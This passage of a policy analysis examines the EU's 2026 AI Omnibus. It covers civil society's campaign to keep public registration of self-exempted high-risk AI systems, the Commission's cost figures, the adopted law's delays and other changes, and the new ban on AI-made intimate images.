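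- Providers would have an incentive to opt out of the rules and undercut competitors that followed them.
- The public would not know which providers had opted out, so people affected by a system would lack the information they needed to challenge an exemption.

The first prediction is the most likely to be right. An authority could still ask companies for their files one by one, but it would have no list to start from and no total count. The second is plausible, but nobody knows how many providers would opt out wrongly, and those that did would still risk a fine. The third is right for most uses, except those in the closed part of the database.

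The signatories cited the Commission's own estimate that registration takes no more than two and a half hours on average, or €100 per company at €40 an hour. They called this saving "severely disproportionate" to the harm.

The Commission's full calculation makes the saving look even smaller. It started with 222,750 companies that use AI and assumed that a third of them also develop it. It then assumed that 10% of those developers have high-risk systems and that at most 20% of that group could use the exemption:

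222,750 × 1/3 × 0.10 × 0.20 = 1,485 companies

Saving 1,485 businesses €100 each comes to €148,500 a year. The European Commission estimated that the whole bill would save between €297.2 million and €433.2 million, so this clause accounted for about 0.05% of the lower figure. Morrison Foerster described the deletion as relief for a "vast number of businesses", which seems overstated if it affected 1,485.

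The Commission said that exempted systems pose no significant risk, so making providers register them would be a disproportionate burden. It added that providers would still have to document their assessments and that authorities could ask to see them. Companies had complained about the registration duty during the consultation. KIBV (2026), the German AI Association, counted the duty's removal among the changes it had asked for.

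This reasoning takes for granted that the provider has classified its system correctly, which is the very thing the register lets other people check.

The €100 figure covers only the time needed to read the rules, register the company once and enter the information for each of its systems. A careful company would probably also pay a lawyer to check its public statement about why its product is exempt. But even if registration cost twenty times as much, the total would be about €3 million, or 1% of the bill's lowest estimated savings, so cost is a poor reason for deleting the requirement.

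The low cost of registration doesn't prove that the register would be very useful. The signatories had no estimate of how many wrong claims it would expose, and an understaffed authority might never look at it.

They could have made more of the Commission's estimate of 1,485, which is a guess based on other guesses and which nobody could check without a register. If 10,000 providers had registered, the Commission would have learned that its estimate was badly wrong or that companies were abusing the exemption. This matters because Article 6(7) obliges the Commission to remove one of the four conditions if there is "concrete and reliable evidence" that people's protection requires it, and the register was an obvious place to look for that evidence.

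### Should companies judge their own risks?

Access Now's objection dates from February 2021, two months before the Commission proposed the Act, when it warned against risk-based regulation, in which a company's duties depend on how dangerous an activity is. Leufer quotes its arguments that people's rights "cannot be put in a balance with companies' interests" and that companies would have an interest in playing down their risks. Access Now preferred the approach of the GDPR, which gives people rights over their data, such as the right to see what a company holds about them, whether or not the company thinks its processing is risky.

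The point about incentives applies directly to Article 6(3), but the one about balancing is harder to defend, because EU law often weighs rights against each other, including the freedom to conduct a business. The GDPR isn't purely rights-based either, and it lets companies make the first judgement about risk. A company has to carry out an impact assessment only when its processing is likely to be high-risk, and it needn't report a data breach that is unlikely to put anyone at risk.

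Leufer feared that the GDPR would become more like the AI Act. The Data Omnibus would give companies more room to refuse people's requests to see their data. Some responses to the Commission's consultation asked for a fully risk-based GDPR. The day before his article appeared, the French and German governments called on the Commission to apply the risk-based approach to the GDPR.

The Commission said the change to access requests was aimed at abuse, such as requests made to provoke a refusal and then claim compensation. The change leaves the first decision to the company, which is what Leufer objected to, but it isn't risk-based regulation in the AI Act's sense because it applies regardless of how dangerous the processing is. The French and German statement is better evidence for his fear than this change.

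Risk-based rules are meant to put the effort where the danger is, or, as Biometric Update put it when reporting on the work of law professor Martin Ebers, "the higher the risk, the stricter the rules". Without the exemption, for example, the CV tool's provider would need a risk management system, data governance and activity logs for a program that changes layouts, and applicants would get little extra protection. In a study that CCIA Europe promoted, Ebers argued that the Act isn't risk-based enough, partly because too little evidence supports its high-risk classification. If he is right, the exemption helps correct a high-risk list that is too broad.

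Someone who agrees with Ebers could still want to keep the register. The provider usually knows its product best, but it also gains the most from a low risk rating. Having an authority review every claim, as in the earlier draft, would have required more staff than many governments had. A public register costs much less and lets competitors, researchers and journalists do some of the checking.

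## What became law in 2026, and how much of what Access Now asked for survived?

The adopted law postpones the high-risk duties to the latest dates the Commission had proposed, despite Access Now's opposition to any delay. It keeps the public register entry for providers that exempt themselves, as Access Now had asked, but the entry contains less information.

### From bill to law

The European Parliament adopted its position on the AI Omnibus in March 2026 by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions, and governments had agreed on theirs by mid-April. On 15 April, just before negotiations began, Access Now and 40 other organisations published *Safeguard the AI Act*, an open letter on EDRi's site asking both sides to reject the Omnibus. Negotiators reached a deal early on 7 May. National ambassadors approved it on 13 May, according to Agence Europe's *EU ambassadors approve provisional agreement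 on AI Omnibus package* (2026). Two parliamentary committees approved it on 2 June by 93 votes to 4, with 15 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *Provisional agreement on ‘digital omnibus’ gets green light* (2026). The full Parliament passed it on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026), and the Council adopted it on 29 June. The law appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July, six days before the Annex III duties would have begun.

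Between March and June, support in Parliament fell from 89% to 65% of those voting or abstaining, while votes against rose by only twelve. *A Vote Less Consensus-Driven Than It Seems* (Szczepanski, 2026) reported that the right-wing Patriots for Europe refused to back the compromise, and that most French members of the liberal and socialist groups abstained. These groups disagree about most things, so counting all the abstentions as support for the April letter would be a mistake.

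That letter asked for much more than Access Now's February letter, which had asked lawmakers to drop only the three paragraphs on registration. By April, Parliament and the governments had both put the registration duty back. The signatories welcomed this but wanted the full entry restored. They now also worried that Parliament's proposed changes to how the Act treats AI in regulated products would weaken protection for patients in particular. Parliament wanted to make some of these changes through thirteen delegated acts, which are rules the Commission can issue without a new law.

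### What Access Now asked for and what it got

| Request | Access Now's part | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No delay to the high-risk duties | Signed the July 2025 letter | Refused. Annex III duties start on 2 December 2027 and Annex I duties on 2 August 2028 |
| An impact assessment and public consultation before any change | Signed the July 2025 letter | Refused |
| An Advisory Forum | Signed the July 2025 letter | Granted in June 2026, after the deal |
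| Keep registration for self-exempted systems | Published its own letter in February 2026 | Granted, with a shorter entry |
| Restore the full register entry | Signed the April 2026 letter | Refused |
| Keep direct access to documents for fundamental rights bodies | Signed the April 2026 letter | Mostly refused |
| Leave Annex I alone | Signed the April 2026 letter | Partly granted. Only machinery moved |
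| Reject the whole bill | Signed the April 2026 letter and helped write the June analysis | Refused |

Lawmakers changed the delay in one way, by dropping the Commission's movable starting date and keeping only the two final dates. Parliament wanted this for predictability, and CCIA Europe had also asked for it. The change deals with the objection that companies could gain by leaving the standards unfinished.

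Lawmakers could postpone the duties again, and if the standards are late in 2027, companies will have the same argument they had in 2025. The preamble to the EU regulation says only that the Commission "should ensure" that supporting measures are ready in time.

In the same preamble, lawmakers come close to Access Now's argument on registration, calling it "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability" that providers register these systems. The shorter entry will still state which exemption condition the provider relies on, but not why the product meets it or where it is on sale. A Portuguese regulator could therefore see that a provider claims its CV tool performs only a narrow procedural task, but not whether the tool is on sale in Portugal.

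The saving from this must be tiny, since even the full entry would have cost companies very little.

### The other changes

AI in machinery was the hardest issue in the final negotiations, according to EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), an analysis of the deal by nine organisations, including Access Now. The deal moves machinery out of the Act's own high-risk regime and requires the Commission to write matching requirements into the EU's machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028. Naranjo, in *The AI Omnibus*, an article for the rights group Liberties, called this outcome a direct demand of German industry. The nine organisations doubted that a product safety law could deal with bias or the surveillance of workers.

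The gap may be smaller than they feared. The Commission has to carry over most of the Act's requirements for providers, though it does not have to carry over the duties of employers who use the machines. Software meant for managing workers is also high-risk under Annex III, so it should stay covered wherever it runs.

For other products, such as toys and medical devices, the Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify which of the Act's duties it can relax where a product law already protects people equally well. Companies will be able to argue about Annex I again when it does so.

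Fundamental rights impact assessments survived. Certain deployers, such as public bodies, must still assess how a high-risk system could affect people's rights before they use it, but they may reuse relevant parts of their data protection assessment. EDRi warned that some deployers would use this as a shortcut. The change was hardly a defeat, though, because ECNL, which helped write the joint analysis, had itself recommended such cross-references in an earlier guide.

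Bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality authorities, fared worse. They now have to go through the market surveillance authority to see documents that companies keep under the Act. The surveillance authority must respond without undue delay, and the rights bodies keep any direct powers they have under other laws. The extra step will matter most where the surveillance authority is short of staff.

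Companies still have a duty to train their staff, which the Commission had wanted to end, but it is weaker than before. They must take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI but don't have to guarantee any particular level of it.

Companies with fewer than 750 employees and less than €150 million in turnover get some of the relief that the Act had reserved for smaller firms, including simpler technical documentation and lower maximum fines. The joint analysis rightly objects that size is a poor guide to how dangerous a company's AI is, but these companies still have to meet the requirements for high-risk systems.

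The last change expands the use of sensitive data, such as people's ethnicity or health, to find and correct bias in AI. Providers of high-risk systems could already do this under strict conditions. The new law extends this to deployers and to AI that isn't high-risk, provided that no other data would work and that whoever uses the sensitive data deletes it afterwards. The joint analysis warns that this could make sensitive data a normal part of AI development, and that regulators have little oversight of AI outside the high-risk category. Both risks are real. But it's hard to tell whether a tool treats an ethnic group unfairly without knowing who belongs to it, so this change could also help the people the Act is meant to protect.

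### Should Parliament have voted the deal down?

The joint analysis acknowledges that lawmakers stopped the worst proposals, but still asks MEPs to reject the deal. EDRi's office coordinated the text and named Access Now as one of four groups that contributed significantly, so the analysis is better evidence of Access Now's own view than the letters it only signed.

The groups objected mainly to the precedent. If companies can get a law's duties reopened before they apply, the time between adoption and application becomes a second round of lawmaking. The groups expected companies to try this with other digital laws, and told lawmakers not to present "limited damage control as victories".

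A no vote on 16 June would have preserved the full register entry and kept machinery under the Act. But the high-risk duties would have begun on their original date in August, less than seven weeks later, while standards and national authorities were still behind schedule. The groups had asked for better support for companies instead of a delay. That was a reasonable request in 2025, but nobody could have provided that support in seven weeks.

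The argument about precedent is stronger because it doesn't depend on whether companies were ready. An MEP who objected to the permanent changes might have preferred to pass only the new dates, but by June that was barely possible because the governments would have had to agree to a new text before August.

The institutions' case for the deal was mostly practical. Parliament presented it as a way to help companies while keeping the Act's main provisions. In the preamble, lawmakers repeated the Commission's reasons for the delay and added that the changes would not lower the level of protection. That last claim is hard to accept, if only because products first sold during the delay can stay exempt afterwards.

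BEUC, the consumer organisation, helped draft the July 2025 letter but didn't sign the one in April. Its verdict in *EU adopts the AI Omnibus* (2026) was more mixed. It called the delay the most consequential change and criticised the treatment of machinery, but listed what remained, including stricter rules for credit scoring and for pricing life and health insurance. It welcomed the new ban on AI-made intimate images.

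Critics who wanted a lighter Act were unhappy too. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argued that the Act overregulates high-risk AI and that the changes were "more cosmetic than real". Stan (2026), in *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one*, reported that industry found the wider campaign to cut rules too slow. Their disappointment suggests that companies got much less than the new kind of law some of them had asked for, though it doesn't prove that the deal was balanced.

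### The ban on AI-made intimate images

The AI Omnibus also made the Act stricter in one area by banning AI systems that make realistic intimate images, video or audio of an identifiable person without their consent, and systems that make child sexual abuse material. Both bans have applied since 2 December 2026. BEUC called them an overdue response to the scandal over Grok, the AI tool on the social network X, which people had used to make thousands of sexualised images of women and children.

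The joint analysis agreed that these harms are severe, but objected to how lawmakers had drafted the ban on intimate images. It warned that the ban could affect consensual adult material, sex workers, health information and security research, and that providers would block too much out of caution. It also opposed holding a provider liable simply because someone had found a way around a general-purpose system's safeguards.

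The final text addresses the last point fairly well. A provider breaks the rule only if it intended the system to make such images, or if people can foreseeably and repeatedly make them without significant technical changes and the provider has no reasonable safeguards. A user breaks it only by using a system for the purpose of making such images. The preamble also excludes cartoons and medical uses.

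The worry about blocking too much is harder to dismiss. Providers of general-purpose image generators usually can't verify whether the person in a photograph has consented, and the easiest solution is to block every nude image of a real person.

The groups also objected to the procedure for adding the ban. They wanted lawmakers to use Article 112 of the Act, under which the Commission reviews the list of banned practices and can propose additions, and to properly consult the people affected. This is consistent with their complaint about the rest of the bill, but it would probably have been slower, since any addition would still have needed a new law. The groups were right that the ban made the whole package look better. Parliament put the ban in the headline of its press release, next to "simplification measures".

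### How much did the campaign matter?

ECNL credited civil society with stopping the proposal to delete the registration duty. The timing is consistent with that, since Leufer complained in November 2025 that the public debate had largely missed the proposal, and by mid-April 2026 both Parliament and the governments had rejected it.

But both had other reasons to do so. The Council's presidency had put registration into its 2023 compromise on the exemption, so the governments were partly defending their own deal. Their authorities would also have lost the register. Access Now's letter also had support from outside the usual campaign groups.

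Restoring the duty also cost businesses almost nothing. Giving up the delay would have cost them far more, and the campaign won no concessions on it. Lawmakers may simply have granted the request that was cheapest for businesses.

The April letter had little chance of restoring the full entry. Parliament and the governments had both already cut the reasons and the countries from it, so neither had cause to raise them in the negotiations.

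Access Now probably helped by drawing attention to an obscure clause and asking for something specific that even supporters of the delay could accept. The sequence of events and the campaigners' own accounts are not enough to establish how much it helped.

### From July to December 2026

The registration database that Access Now defended isn't open yet. Henning (2026), in *Civil society warns EU AI Act delays weaken critical safeguards*, reported in late July that the Commission had postponed it to the second half of 2027. It could still be ready by 2 December 2027, when the high-risk duties and the exemption for Annex III systems both start. If it is delayed by another few months, providers will be able to exempt themselves before they have anywhere to register.

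The Advisory Forum now exists. Applications closed in September 2025, and seven months later civil society groups and researchers were still asking the Commission when it would announce the members (Statewatch, *Joint letter to challenge the delay and limited transparency*). The Commission appointed the members on 1 June 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026). The EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA, 2026), a permanent member, counted 174 non-permanent members from more than 700 applicants and gave 19 June as the date of the first meeting.

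That was three days after Parliament's final vote on the AI Omnibus. The Forum had also missed the early work on the guidelines for high-risk systems, as ECNL's *Four things to know about the EU AI Act Advisory Forum* points out. It can still advise on the standards, and its advice may be more useful now that companies have until December 2027 to apply them.

The Data Omnibus has moved more slowly. The governments were due to vote on it on 29 June, the day they adopted the AI Omnibus, but postponed the vote because they disagreed about its content, according to Addleshaw Goddard's *EU AI Act* (2026). EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus is going on summer break. Your rights are not* (2026) attributes this to a blocking minority led by Germany and Poland. Some of the governments that wanted to slow down thought the text didn't loosen the rules enough, so the delay was not a victory for the campaigners.

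The governments agreed on a position on 21 October. Rudl's *EU-Länder einig beim Daten-Omnibus* (2026) summed it up as more AI training and less data protection. For its *Ranking*, the privacy group noyb analysed more than 1,000 amendments proposed in Parliament on the GDPR and ePrivacy rules. On 19 November, a year after the Commission published the package, a coalition of civil society groups, trade unions, academics and companies appealed to lawmakers not to weaken those rules. The French human rights league LDH, one of the signatories, published the appeal as *Un an plus tard, une large coalition lance un appel aux législateurs* (2026).

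The Data Omnibus could also affect which systems are exempt from the AI Act's high-risk rules. The Act denies the exemption to systems that profile people, and whether a system does so depends on what counts as personal data. The Commission proposed to narrow that definition by looking at whether the company holding the data can identify the person. ECNL warned that a developer could then argue that its data isn't personal and that its system therefore doesn't profile anyone. If lawmakers kept the narrower definition and regulators accepted the argument, a tool that scores job applicants could qualify for an exemption that the Act now denies it.
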